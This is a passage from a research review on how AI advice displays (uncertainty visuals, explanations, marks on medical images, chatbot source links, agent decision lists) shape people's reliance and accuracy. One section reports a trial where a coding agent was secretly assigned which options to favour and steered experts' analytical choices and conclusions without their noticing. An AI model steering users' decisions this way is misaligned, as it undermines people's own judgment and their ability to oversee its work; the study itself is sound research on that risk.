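A display can show uncertainty visually if people find numbers hard to interpret. Reyes, Batmaz and Kersten-Oertel (2025), in *Trusting AI*, showed 147 people scenes from three games. Participants chose a move after seeing a simple AI prediction, then chose again after the display added the prediction's uncertainty. In Pac-Man, thicker arrows marked the paths a ghost was more likely to take. In a penalty shoot-out, brighter green marked better places to aim. In Minesweeper, more transparent squares marked less certain predictions.

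People changed their move in 24 percent of cases with arrow size, 56 percent with colour saturation and 11 percent with transparency. These figures do not show which form is most effective, because each appeared in a different game. A player choosing among six targets has more alternatives to switch to than one deciding whether a single square is safe. No group saw the simple prediction twice, so the experiment cannot rule out that some people would have changed their move anyway. It also did not score the moves as right or wrong.

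Trust in the AI rose for 48 percent of participants when they saw the uncertainty and fell for the other 52 percent. It rose for 58 percent of those who started with a negative attitude towards AI. Reyes and colleagues report that arrow size increased both trust and confidence more than transparency did, but they give identical test results for trust and confidence, which suggests a copying error.

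*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* (Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt, 2026) compared two ways of displaying uncertainty on the same task. The 104 participants matched customer emails to prewritten replies, which an AI system had ranked. One group saw a decimal number beside each reply, and the other saw a traffic light. For two of the ten emails, the system ranked a wrong reply first and the right one second.

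| Scores of the first and second reply | Traffic lights | Right answers with numbers | Right answers with traffic lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.24 | Yellow and red | 51 of 53 (96%) | 43 of 51 (84%) |
| 0.57 and 0.43 | Yellow and yellow | 35 of 53 (66%) | 45 of 51 (88%) |

The traffic lights may have led to worse choices on the first email because the right reply was marked red, and to better choices on the second because two yellow lights left the choice open. If so, the effect of a colour code depends on where the designer sets the boundaries between colours. But there was only one email of each kind, so the contents of the emails could also explain the reversal. People also did better with the numbers on an email for which the system was right, and the researchers could not explain why. Because everyone saw some form of uncertainty display, the experiment does not show whether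 either display was better than none.

### Probabilities compared with explanations

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared confidence scores with explanations in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration*. Students in five groups of 20 each solved ten visual puzzles by finding the missing picture in a pattern. One group worked without AI, and the other four saw AI answers, six right and four wrong. One of these four groups saw only the answers. The other three also saw, respectively, a written explanation from a language model, a heatmap, and a probability for each of the eight options.

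Students shown probabilities corrected 37.5 percent of the AI's errors (30 of 80 cases) and followed its right answers 76 percent of the time. Those shown written explanations corrected 16.2 percent of errors (13 of 80) and followed right answers 84 percent of the time. The difference in corrected errors across the four groups with AI was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055). Accuracy in these groups ranged from 53.5 to 60.5 percent, with no significant differences among them, compared with 24.6 percent for students without AI.

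Even a significant result would have been hard to attribute to the display. The explanations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the probabilities from a specialised puzzle-solving network, and the researchers selected the ten puzzles separately for each group so that both groups saw the same number of errors. The errors in the probability group may have been easier to spot. The probabilities were also the network's raw, uncalibrated outputs.

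The probabilities nevertheless contained information that students did not use. Cohen and colleagues calculated that accuracy would have risen from 60.5 to 69.5 percent if the AI's answer had replaced the student's whenever the probability of the AI's top option was more than 10 percentage points above that of the next. In cases with such a lead, students had rejected a right answer from the AI 23 times and corrected a wrong one only five times.

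On logic questions from a law school admission test, students did best with written explanations. Another 80 students got 72.5 percent right with explanations from ChatGPT-5, 55.5 percent with explanations by experts, 48.5 percent with the AI's answer alone and 47 percent with probabilities. With the ChatGPT-5 explanations, they followed 89 percent of the AI's right answers and corrected 47.5 percent of its wrong ones. The probabilities were a poor guide on these questions because the model often assigned very high probabilities to wrong answers.

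Cohen and colleagues suggest that verbal explanations suit verbal problems better than visual problems. The prompts may also have mattered. For the logic questions, the researchers asked the model to comment on every answer option, which gave students something to compare. For the visual puzzles, they asked it only to explain the best choice. They conclude that no form of support was consistently best, and they call the advantage of showing probabilities on the visual puzzles only descriptive.

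Confidence displays have affected how often people agree with the AI more clearly than how accurate their decisions are. The calibrated scores in the income task made people follow confident predictions more often but did not improve their decisions. The similarity ratings improved accuracy by about one point but did not help people reject errors. The effect on agreement also varies. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched answers in a question-answering task, and that its effect depended substantially on the quality of the explanation.

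## Marks on medical images and maps

A mark on the image itself, such as a box around a spot on an X-ray, shows a doctor a specific place to inspect, whereas a low confidence score can only warn that the recommendation may be wrong. The mark also keeps the doctor's eyes on the image. A separate panel can draw them away, as the written reasons drew the nurses' gaze from the schedule.

But a mark also affects how people search. A radiologist working without AI scans the lungs for anything unusual. If the AI has drawn a box on the image, the radiologist will probably look there first and may stop searching after judging what is inside it. False marks can make healthy tissue look suspicious, and diseased areas can seem safe if they are unmarked.

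Average results can hide this harm. Suppose 100 X-rays each contain one tumour, and an AI system marks 90 of the tumours. Without marks, a radiologist finds 75 of those 90 and 5 of the other 10. With marks, the radiologist finds 86 of the 90 and 2 of the 10. The total rises from 80 to 88, but the radiologist now misses 8 of the 10 unmarked tumours instead of 5.

### Boxes on chest X-rays

*Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026) is a pilot study that tracked the eyes of three radiologists as they looked for lung nodules and masses in 180 chest X-rays. The researchers drew boxes on the images to imitate an AI system that was right on 80 percent of diseased images and 80 percent of healthy ones. They boxed 96 of the 120 lesions and put a false box on 12 of the 60 healthy images. The radiologists knew the system's supposed accuracy.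 They read every image with the boxes and then, at least two weeks later, without them.

The gaze analysis covered only images with a correctly boxed lesion. With boxes, the radiologists looked at the lesion 1.3 seconds sooner and for 1.3 seconds longer. They also spent 4.9 seconds longer on each image and looked at 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs. Matsumoto and colleagues interpret this to mean that the radiologists found lesions quickly and then checked thoroughly.

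Part of this interpretation is uncertain because all the readers saw the images with boxes first, so practice or memory may have made the second session quicker and less thorough. But practice would also have helped readers find lesions sooner in the second session, and they found lesions sooner in the first. The study is therefore stronger evidence that boxes direct readers' eyes to lesions than that boxes make readers search more of the image.

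The three radiologists also used the boxes very differently.

| Correct answers, without boxes → with boxes | Radiologist 1 | Radiologist 2 | Radiologist 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion correctly boxed (96 images) | 70% → 83% | 82% → 99% | 64% → 85% |
| Lesion present, no box anywhere (12 images) | 7 → 8 | 8 → 2 | 5 → 7 |
| Healthy, with a false box (12 images) | 12 → 11 | 7 → 2 | 12 → 10 |

Radiologist 2 did best when the box was right and much worse when it was missing or false. With boxes, this reader was right on 81 percent of diseased images and 82 percent of healthy ones, almost exactly the accuracy of the simulated system. Radiologist 2 also missed six extra lesions, which an average across the three readers would not have shown. This reader was the fastest and covered the least of the lungs, both with and without boxes, but three readers are too few to show whether quick readers generally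 depend more on marks.

### A narrower search in mammograms

Matsumoto and colleagues contrast their results with those of a larger 2025 study by Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*. Twelve radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them from women with breast cancer, with and without a commercial AI system. The system marked calcium deposits with diamonds and soft-tissue lesions with circles (pictured in Healthcare in Europe's *An additional set of eyes*). It also gave each marked region a suspicion score of up to 100.

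| Change with AI marks | Chest X-rays (3 radiologists) | Mammograms (12 radiologists) |
|---|---|---|
| Reading time | +4.9 seconds | +1.4 seconds (not significant) |
| Time until first look at the lesion | −1.3 seconds | +0.4 seconds (not significant) |
| Time spent looking at the lesion | +1.3 seconds | +1.0 second |
| Area covered by gaze | Up 10.5 percentage points | Down from 11.1% to 9.5% |

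In both studies, the radiologists looked at lesions for longer when the AI system marked them. In the mammography study, however, they examined less of the rest of the image, with coverage falling for 10 of the 12 radiologists. Coverage levels differ widely between the studies, partly because the X-ray study counted everything near the path of the gaze, while the mammography study counted only the area around points where the eye rested. It is harder to explain why coverage rose in the X-ray study but fell in the mammography study. The cause could be the order of the sessions in the X-ray study or differences between the two kinds of image.

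The narrower search did not visibly reduce the radiologists' accuracy on average. They rated how suspicious each mammogram was, and with AI the chance that a random cancer case got a higher rating than a random healthy one rose from 93 to 97 percent. They recalled 87 percent of the women with cancer for further tests, compared with 82 percent without AI, and correctly cleared 91 percent of the healthy women, compared with 89 percent. The last two differences were not statistically significant.

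Reading time hardly changed overall, but it shifted between cases. *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation* (Gommers, 2026), a dissertation that includes the study, reports that with AI, radiologists spent less time on healthy cases that they cleared in both sessions and more time on cancers that they had missed when working alone. This is a sensible way to divide attention as long as the system's low scores are right.

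### Cancers without a mark

*Automation bias in action*, a pilot study from the University of Nottingham by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, tested what happens when the scores are wrong. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with it. The set included 14 cancers that the AI missed and 14 healthy cases that it marked.

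AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reported in July 2026 that the median reader found 71 percent of the AI's missed cancers when reading alone, but 39 percent with the AI. Practice is unlikely to explain the drop, since it should have improved the second reading. On healthy cases with false marks, readers did better with the AI, correctly clearing 39 percent instead of 21 percent. This may have happened because a low suspicion score beside a mark reassured readers about a spot that had worried them. In one healthy case, where the marks had scores of 35 and 10 percent, the number of readers who wrongly flagged something fell from six to two with the AI.

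Gommers also ran a second experiment, in which nine radiologists read 150 mammograms three times: once without AI, once with all marks shown from the start, and once with the marks hidden until they clicked a button. The mammograms were chosen to include many AI errors. For the 102 cases that the system scored well, the chance that a radiologist rated a cancer as more suspicious than a healthy case was 90 percent without AI and 97 percent with either display. For the 48 that it scored badly, this chance was 38 percent without AI, 23 percent with marks on request and 21 percent with marks shown from the start. The chance was below 50 percent even without AI because these cancers looked harmless and many of the healthy cases looked suspicious.

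The reported percentages imply that only nine of the 48 badly scored cases were cancers, which gave the nine radiologists 81 chances in total to find one. They detected a cancer 22 times without AI, 16 times with marks on request and 10 times with marks shown at once. None of these differences was significant, and the gap between 16 and 10 is probably due to chance. Both displays immediately put each mammogram in a risk category, and a cancer the AI had missed appeared as "low" risk with no marks to request. Having marks on request could therefore not protect the radiologists from this kind of error. Seven of the nine nevertheless preferred it.

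It is less clear that the readers missed these cancers because they never looked at them. In the Nottingham study, readers' gaze on unmarked cancers changed only slightly with AI. They made 0.44 fixations per second with AI and 0.47 without it, and each fixation was 0.02 seconds shorter with AI. In her first study, Gommers separated missed cancers that radiologists had barely looked at from those they had looked at for longer but still dismissed. The second group made up a larger share of the misses with AI, although the difference was not significant. Readers may therefore see the abnormality but take the absence of a mark as evidence that it is harmless.

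Marks may be more useful against a wrong recommendation than against a missing one. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment by Pesapane and colleagues in which radiologists followed deliberately wrong AI advice in 65 of 180 readings when they saw it first. When they saw it after their own reading, they abandoned a right answer in 61 of 180. Heatmaps on the images cut both rates by about half, but the wrong advice still misled the radiologists in about one in five cases. Heatmaps on résumés had no such benefit in the experiments by Cecil and colleagues, perhaps because a radiologist can judge a highlighted patch of tissue at a glance, while a highlighted word doesn't help much in judging whether an applicant meets all the criteria.

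### A card that sends the reader back to the image

A panel can also direct attention to the image without marking it. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (Han, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested an "evidence card" with 56 medical students and doctors. Each participant judged whether 24 chest X-rays showed fluid around the lungs. The AI's advice was right for 18 images and wrong for 6, and participants did not know how often it erred.

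Half the participants could click "View evidence" to open the card. It named a region to check and signs to look for there, such as a blunted angle at the bottom of the lung. It had no heatmap, confidence score or further diagnosis, so users had to find the region on the X-ray themselves.

| When the advice was wrong | Without card | With card |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze switches between advice and image | 6.0 | 8.5 |
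| Time spent looking at the image | 4.3 seconds | 5.1 seconds |
| Followed the wrong advice | 49% | 44% |
| Followed it without any recorded check | 38% | 31% |

The differences in gaze were significant. The number of switches also rose when the advice was right, but the proportional increase was only about half as large. Because the AI was wrong about the same six images for everyone, those images may have been harder to judge. This doesn't affect the comparison between people with and without the card, because they all saw the same images. People with the card took longer overall but divided their time in much the same way, so they did not spend a larger share of it on the X-ray.

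It is uncertain whether the card improved decisions. Accuracy on these images was 51 percent without the card and 56 or 57 percent with it. Each group made 168 such decisions, which gives a margin of error of about 11 percentage points or more. Han and colleagues do not treat the difference as evidence of better diagnosis.

The fall in unchecked acceptance is also weaker evidence than it seems, because only one group had a card, and opening it counted as a check, as did actions such as zooming in. Even so, the difference in unchecked acceptance was not significant when the advice was wrong. The data also do not separate card openings from other checks, so the extra switches could have come from people who read the card or from people whom the button only reminded to look again.

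### Unsafe doses in intensive care

In intensive care, physicians examine a patient and several instruments, and the AI's advice appears on a separate screen. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues studied this arrangement in an earlier simulation (*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, 2024). Nineteen physicians wore eye-tracking glasses while they examined a mannequin, read its vital signs and chart, and prescribed fluid and a drug that raises blood pressure. They then saw recommended doses with four explanations and could change their prescription. Each physician treated six simulated patients, four with safe recommendations and two with extreme overdoses or underdoses.

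Physicians looked at the AI screen more often when the advice was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations per patient compared with 704 when it was safe, an increase of 37 percent. Average fixations on each explanation rose by 25 percent, from 75 to 94, which was not statistically significant. Nagendran and colleagues attribute the extra attention almost entirely to the recommendation itself, but the study was too small to rule out a real increase in attention to the explanations.

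The physicians' final doses of the blood-pressure drug differed from the unsafe recommendations by 0.30 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.04 for the safe ones. They evidently resisted many of the dangerous doses, but the experiment gives little sign that the explanations helped, and it could hardly have done so. Each patient's explanations were the same whether the recommended dose was safe or unsafe, so studying them closely would not have revealed a fault specific to the unsafe dose. There was also no group without explanations for comparison.

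Gaze did not predict how far physicians moved towards the advice, whereas in Cao and Huang's puzzle, gaze share correlated weakly with agreement. The physicians also did not look more at the explanations they later rated as useful, so their ratings would not have shown which explanations they had read.

### Boxes on the retina, by stage of disease

Boxes may help most when the signs of disease are small and easy to overlook. *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* (Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with diabetic retinopathy, in which diabetes damages the retina. The model scores small patches of a photograph separately and averages the scores to classify the image, so the boxes show patches that contributed most to the result. In a sample of images on which doctors had marked the damage, 96 percent of the boxes contained a lesion.

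Six ophthalmologists, three of whom also wrote the study, judged whether photographs showed the disease. They worked under three conditions: without AI, with the AI's verdict and confidence, and with the verdict, confidence and up to 12 boxes on the photograph. Each condition had 60 photographs, 20 each of healthy eyes, mild disease and moderate disease. The AI was right on 15 of every 20.

| | Without AI | Verdict and confidence | Verdict, confidence and boxes |
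|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, healthy eyes | 57% | 84% | 82% |
| Accuracy, mild disease | 48% | 62% | 73% |
| Accuracy, moderate disease | 78% | 82% | 81% |
| Accuracy, all photographs | 61% | 76% | 79% |
| Time per photograph | 15.2 seconds | 15.9 seconds | 11.7 seconds |

*The figures for moderate disease follow from the other published accuracies.*

Most of the overall gain came from the verdict. The boxes seem to have helped with mild disease, where accuracy was 12 percentage points higher than with the verdict alone, but this difference was not significant. Djoumessi and colleagues conclude that explanations were most effective for difficult decisions. They base this on the finding that, for mild disease, only the version with boxes was significantly better than no AI, which is a weaker test than comparing the two AI displays directly.

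The time saving of about four seconds is clearer. Doctors may have gone straight to the boxed patches instead of searching the whole retina. However, the study does not report varying the order of the three conditions. If the doctors did them in numbered order, practice may have contributed to the saving. The analysis also treated all answers as independent, although they came from only six doctors.

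Accuracy did not change significantly when the AI was wrong, and the researchers conclude that its errors did no harm. But six doctors judging 15 such photographs gave only 90 answers per condition, too few to rule out a change of ten points in either direction. The boxes may also have been poor at exposing false alarms, because a doctor who checked them would often have found something abnormal. When two clinicians examined 30 healthy images that the model had confidently called diseased, the boxes typically contained real abnormalities, though not enough for a diagnosis.

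### See-through walls or a small map

Augmented-reality headsets can place marks on a whole building. In *Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?* (2026, first released in 2025), Liu, Suma Rosenberg and colleagues expected such marks to improve reliance, because people would no longer have to match a map to their surroundings.

The 32 participants stood in a two-floor building and had 20 seconds to decide which of four virtual coffee machines would give them a coffee soonest. They had to weigh the walking distance, at one metre per second, against the queue, at 15 seconds per person. A headset showed them either a see-through view, with the machines and queues at full size behind the real walls, or a small floor plan. Everyone used both displays with and without AI suggestions, for eight decisions each.

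The best machine scored 1 point, the two middling ones 0.5 and the worst 0. In every eight decisions, the AI suggested the best machine five times, a middling one twice and the worst once, so its suggestions averaged 0.75 points.

| | Small map | See-through view |
|---|---|---|
| Median score without AI | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| Median score with AI | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Accepted a suggestion that was not the best, per 8 decisions | 0.72 | 1.41 |
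| Rejected a suggestion for a worse machine, per 8 decisions | 0.84 | 1.63 |
| Average response time with AI | 12.1 seconds | 13.0 seconds |

Overreliance was about twice as high with the see-through view as with the map. In the see-through view, people scored 0.20 higher than when working alone if the AI was right, and 0.16 lower if it was wrong. With the map, neither change was significant. Liu and colleagues describe the problem as mainly overreliance, because people accepted poor suggestions more often than someone choosing at random would have. But people using the see-through view also rejected suggestions in favor of worse choices about twice as often as with the map. The see-through view therefore seems to have made people worse at telling good suggestions from poor ones, as well as more willing to accept suggestions.

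A likely cause is that people made worse decisions with the see-through view even without AI, so they had less basis for checking a suggestion. In interviews, some said the virtual people in the queues overlapped and were hard to count. Machines behind a wall also looked close even when the walking route was long. With the map, 22 of the 32 participants said they usually chose a machine first and then consulted the AI, whereas with the see-through view people often started from the AI's suggestion. Some also found suggestions more convincing when they appeared as realistic objects in the building.

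Relying on the AI made some sense with the see-through view, since accepting every suggestion would have scored 0.75, more than people achieved with or without its help. With the map, people working without the AI did better than the AI. The see-through view showed queues as human figures and the map used simple symbols, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the marks' position from that of their form. A see-through view with a number above each machine might have been much easier to check.

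Participants located the chosen machine more accurately with the see-through view. After each decision, they pointed to where they thought it was. The median participant was wrong 8 percent of the time with the map and never with the see-through view.

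## Sources and decision records in chatbots and agents

An AI's mark on an X-ray points to one place and informs one judgment. A chatbot's answer may contain a dozen claims, and an AI agent carries out a task in many steps without asking the user about each one, then delivers the finished work. Their recommendations are therefore spread over many claims and choices, some of which the user may never see.

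*Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a teacher who asks an agent what aquarium tickets cost for 50 children and 6 adults. The teacher confirms that the agent's price matches the aquarium's website and has the agent buy the tickets. On arrival, the school has to pay a surcharge because the agent had assumed that all the children lived in the state. The price was a correct answer to the question, and nothing on the screen prompted the teacher to think about residency.

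A display can help users check such output by linking claims to sources or by listing the agent's choices and the alternatives it passed over.

### Links under a chatbot's answer

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested source links in a preregistered experiment with 308 people. Participants answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. For each question, they saw one response from a fictitious chatbot. The response contained the answer alone, the answer with a paragraph of explanation, the answer with three clickable links, or the answer with both the explanation and the links. Each participant saw every version once with a right answer and once with a wrong one.

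| | Answer alone | With explanation | With links | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed a right answer | 67% | 78% | 73% | 80% |
| Followed a wrong answer | 78% | 83% | 68% | 77% |
| Minutes per question, right answer | 1.05 | 1.08 | 1.24 | 1.30 |
| Minutes per question, wrong answer | 0.89 | 1.05 | 1.39 | 1.44 |
| Opened a link, right answer | – | – | 28% | 25% |
| Opened a link, wrong answer | – | – | 28% | 22% |

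Explanations made people follow both right and wrong answers more often, as in many of the earlier experiments. Links made people follow more right answers and fewer wrong ones, but people who had links and no explanation still followed right answers only 5 percentage points more often than wrong ones. When the answer came alone, people followed wrong answers more often than right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, which made the wrong answers seem more plausible.

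The best version depends on how often the chatbot is right. Showing links alone, rather than links with an explanation, lowered people's accuracy by 6.5 percentage points when the chatbot's answer was right and raised it by 8.7 points when the answer was wrong. If people behaved the same way regardless of the chatbot's accuracy, they would do equally well with either version when the chatbot is right 57 percent of the time. With a chatbot that is right 90 percent of the time, they would answer 69 percent of questions correctly with links alone, 74 percent with both, and 90 percent if they accepted every answer.

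Explanations also made people less likely to say they would ask a follow-up question. When a wrong answer appeared without links or an explanation, people said they would ask one 65 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent when it came with links and 28 percent when it came with an explanation. In a real conversation, a follow-up question might have exposed the error, but participants in this experiment could not ask one.

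Three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. For example, Theta answered "yes" to the question about Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People followed these three explanations 70 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent for the other nine. Kim and colleagues did not plant the contradictions, so the difference may have arisen because those three questions were easier. Most people still accepted answers that they could have rejected by reading the explanation closely.

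### Links that most people left closed

Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link, just as many people never looked at other optional details. Another 45 opened at least one link for each of the four questions that had them. Overall, participants opened links 26 percent of the time. The rate was 64 percent in a preliminary study in which 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT, perhaps because they knew someone was listening.

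When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link gave the right answer 37 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for people who didn't. Those who opened links also took about twice as long per question. But people chose whether to click, which can bias this comparison.

Comparing all responses with links to all responses without them avoids this problem. When Theta was wrong, accuracy was about 27 percent with links and 19.5 percent without, a gain of 8 points. People opened a link in only a quarter of these cases. If the whole gain came from opened links, opening one raised accuracy by about 32 points, from 5 to 37 percent. The true figure could be much smaller, because the 8-point gain has a margin of error of about 5 points. Links may also have made some people more careful even without opening them.

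The links could equally have had the opposite effect, since several participants wrote that an answer seemed more credible simply because it had links. This did little harm in the experiment, because the links came from the search engine Perplexity and led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages. Kim and colleagues warn that chatbots often cite pages that do not support their statements and sometimes invent sources. Users cannot detect these problems without opening the links.

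### Evidence without a verdict

A display can also show the evidence an AI found without showing its answer. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) gave people an AI assistant for checking the facts in AI output, which made them more accurate. However, showing the assistant's labels, explanations and confidence led to overreliance, while showing only search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust.

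This fits the results for Theta, where links helped people reject errors but explanations did not. In Kornowicz's income experiment, evidence without a recommendation brought no clear benefit, but that evidence only described the model's calculation, whereas a search result gives people information about the claim they are checking.

Jain and colleagues also found that combining human and AI ratings based on the AI's confidence was more accurate than using either alone. The gain may be small on other tasks. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), combining the two raised accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points over the AI alone. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9 percent of items, so a perfect rule for choosing between them could have added at most 8.9 points. A display that gives people new evidence could raise that limit by helping them correctly answer more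 of the items the AI gets wrong.

### What an agent settles along the way

Much of an agent's work consists of choosing between defensible options, and these choices can change its conclusions. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), AI agents analysed the same survey data to answer one question about immigration and welfare. The 4,392 analyses that passed a methodological review supported a wide range of conclusions. Someone who receives only one of these analyses cannot tell from it how different the others are.

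*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin), a randomised trial published in October 2026, tested who makes the analytical decisions when an expert works with an agent. Fifty practitioners of causal inference, the statistical study of cause and effect, used Anthropic's Claude Code to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative, then recommended whether to expand or end it. The work included four analytical decisions, each with two defensible options. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists some of them, such as whether to measure yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost.

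For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent made the best honest case for that option to participants, who did not know about the coin flip. If the agent had no influence, participants would choose the favoured option half the time, whatever their own preferences. They chose it 86 percent of the time, as one would expect if the agent determined 72 of every 100 choices and half of the other 28 matched the favoured option by chance.

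The agent also had a randomly assigned lean on the final recommendation. This lean raised the share of people who chose the favoured policy by 17 percentage points, which was not quite significant (p = 0.069). But the agent's leans on the four earlier decisions alone predicted 82 percent of the final recommendations, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common one. This exploratory result suggests that the agent influenced the conclusion largely through the earlier choices, which a display that explains only the conclusion would not show.

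Neither option was wrong, so following the agent was not overreliance in the usual sense, and working with it had clear benefits. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, reports serious flaws in 6 percent of analyses done with the agent and 55 percent of those done without it. The median time was 65 minutes with the agent and 90 without. A display that made experts distrust everything the agent did could therefore do more harm than good.

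Delegation does not always have this benefit. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) describes 20 professionals who used an agent for a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more work to the agent finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, and they finished less of the test.

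The farming trial did not test a display, but it shows that one would have to counter participants' tendency to treat the agent's advice as their own. When they justified their choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments, and only 15 percent mentioned the agent. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. A bare list of decisions would have given them little new information, because they later recalled most of their decisions accurately. They may instead have needed an equally good case for the other option, or a view of the result it would have produced.

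According to IT之家, the researchers suggest that agents present the strongest arguments for both sides or ask for the user's view first. Asking first may not be enough, because participants in the trial who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch when the agent favoured the other option than when it agreed with them. This evidence is fairly strong for a sample of 50, although KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started.

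### Several analyses instead of one

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, at the University of Washington, tested a display that shows alternative ways to analyze the data. Their 48 participants knew some statistics but were not experts. Each reviewed analyses of two questions: whether having children affects the rate of extramarital affairs, and how group size affects capuchin monkeys' chances of winning a fight. The researchers had nine defensible analyses of each question, with results ranging from negative to positive.

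For one question, participants saw a single analysis, either the one with the highest result or the one with the lowest. The screen listed its main choices, with reasons and code. For the other question, they saw three or all nine analyses in a grid. Each column was an analysis with its result at the top, and filled boxes marked its choices, such as whether to take gender into account. Participants gave their own estimate before and after seeing the analyses. The researchers described the analyses as AI-generated, although human experts had specified the choices and AI had written the code and the reasons.

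The main measure was the weight of advice, or how far people moved their estimates towards a displayed result. The weight on an extreme result was 0.28 lower when people saw several analyses, with a plausible range of 0.15 to 0.41. Their final estimates were also closer to the median of the nine analyses. They spent 138 seconds longer reviewing the output and rated the task 0.67 points more demanding on a nine-point scale. They rated the presentation 0.41 points harder to follow.

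Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues describe this as a fall in overreliance, but it could happen without people becoming more critical. Suppose someone expects an effect of 0, sees a single result of 10 and moves to 5. If the screen also shows results of 4 and −2, moving only to 3 is a sensible response to the extra numbers, even if the person ignores how the analyses differ. The experiment shows that people use alternatives when they see them, but not that they examined the agent's choices more closely or that their conclusions were more accurate, since the questions had no agreed answer.

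Using the most extreme results also made a single analysis as misleading as possible. An agent that chose an analysis near the median would have misled people less. Seeing the alternatives hardly increased people's stated uncertainty, even though the alternatives disagreed about the direction of the effect.

People needed help thinking of alternatives. When the researchers asked participants what they would try next, only six of the 48 named a specific different model or variable. About two-thirds preferred the display with several analyses. One participant wanted the AI to mark the analysis it recommended, which could bring back the kind of influence the farming trial measured.

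The best number of alternatives to display is unclear. The researchers suggest that three may be a good compromise between understanding and effort, but their comparison of three with nine was too imprecise to show this. Reviewing nine took an estimated 26 seconds longer, with a plausible range from 64 seconds less to 115 seconds more. The three were the lowest, median and highest results, so an agent would have to run all nine analyses to select them.

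### Decisions listed while the agent works

Showing alternatives afterwards adds review time, but users also have idle time while an agent runs. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto, 2026) presents Sidecar, a side panel designed for these waits. Sidecar lists decisions the user's instructions left open, such as the formula an agent chose for the number of dishes at a shared meal. Users can click on a decision to see the code or other evidence behind it. The panel also suggests ideas to explore and includes a chat where users can ask about the work without changing it.

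Sixteen employees of a large technology company each did two tasks of about 15 minutes, one with the panel and one without. Half built small web applications and half made short videos. The typical wait lasted a little over a minute.

| | Without panel | With panel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of waiting time in other browser tabs | 35% | 13% |
| Waits during which the user left the agent's tab | 26 of 56 | 7 of 63 |
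| Felt involved in what the AI was doing (median, 1–7) | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| Considered alternatives they would not have thought of (median, 1–7) | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Mental demand (median, 1–7) | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Participants opened 45 of the 112 decisions and ideas listed in the panel, or 40 percent. This understates how many they consulted, because they could read the short headings without clicking. Six people said the panel helped them notice unwanted decisions before the agent finished. One realised what kind of game the agent was building in time to step in, whereas without the panel they understood this only when they saw the result.

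Pu and colleagues did not measure how often people accepted the agent's decisions, how long they took to review its work, or whether the finished applications and videos were better. The study therefore shows that people paid more attention and put in more effort, but not that they deferred less to the agent. It also tested the panel as a whole, so the chat or the ideas could account for much of the change. Fourteen of the 16 participants used the chat, sending 54 messages in total.

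Some of the extra attention went to the panel, which many participants said they looked at more than the agent's code. A similar shift occurred in the nurse-scheduling experiment. Some participants also found it tiring when new suggestions arrived while they were still considering the last one.

The decisions that should be listed depend on the user. A designer without a coding background saw gaps in an algorithm but had been happy to leave those to the agent. She wanted to know where it had got the spacing and the fonts. A long record of the agent's choices would have helped the teacher buying aquarium tickets only if the assumption about residency had stood out.

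## How task difficulty changes the effect of a display

A list of an agent's decisions, like the links under a chatbot's answer, helps only people who check it, and checking takes more effort in some cases than in others. A display might help more with hard cases, because people need more support, or less, because they have less basis for judging that support. Experiments have found both, partly because researchers use "difficulty" to mean different things.

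### Three kinds of difficulty

Difficulty usually means how much effort a task takes without AI, which researchers measure by how long people take or how often they are right. Checking an answer can be easier or harder than finding one. A Sudoku puzzle may take half an hour to solve but only a minute or two to check. Predicting whether a student will graduate takes a few seconds, but nobody can check the prediction until years later. How hard a case feels can also differ from how much effort it requires.

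Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, distinguish objective complexity, such as the number of facts a person has to combine, from the complexity a person experiences. Researchers can set objective complexity in advance, but they have to ask people how hard a case feels, and the answers can be unreliable. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, planned to ask people to rate difficulty after every decision but dropped this during testing. Ratings could drift, because someone might give the first three cases the lowest rating and then see easier ones. The question also distracted people from the decisions.

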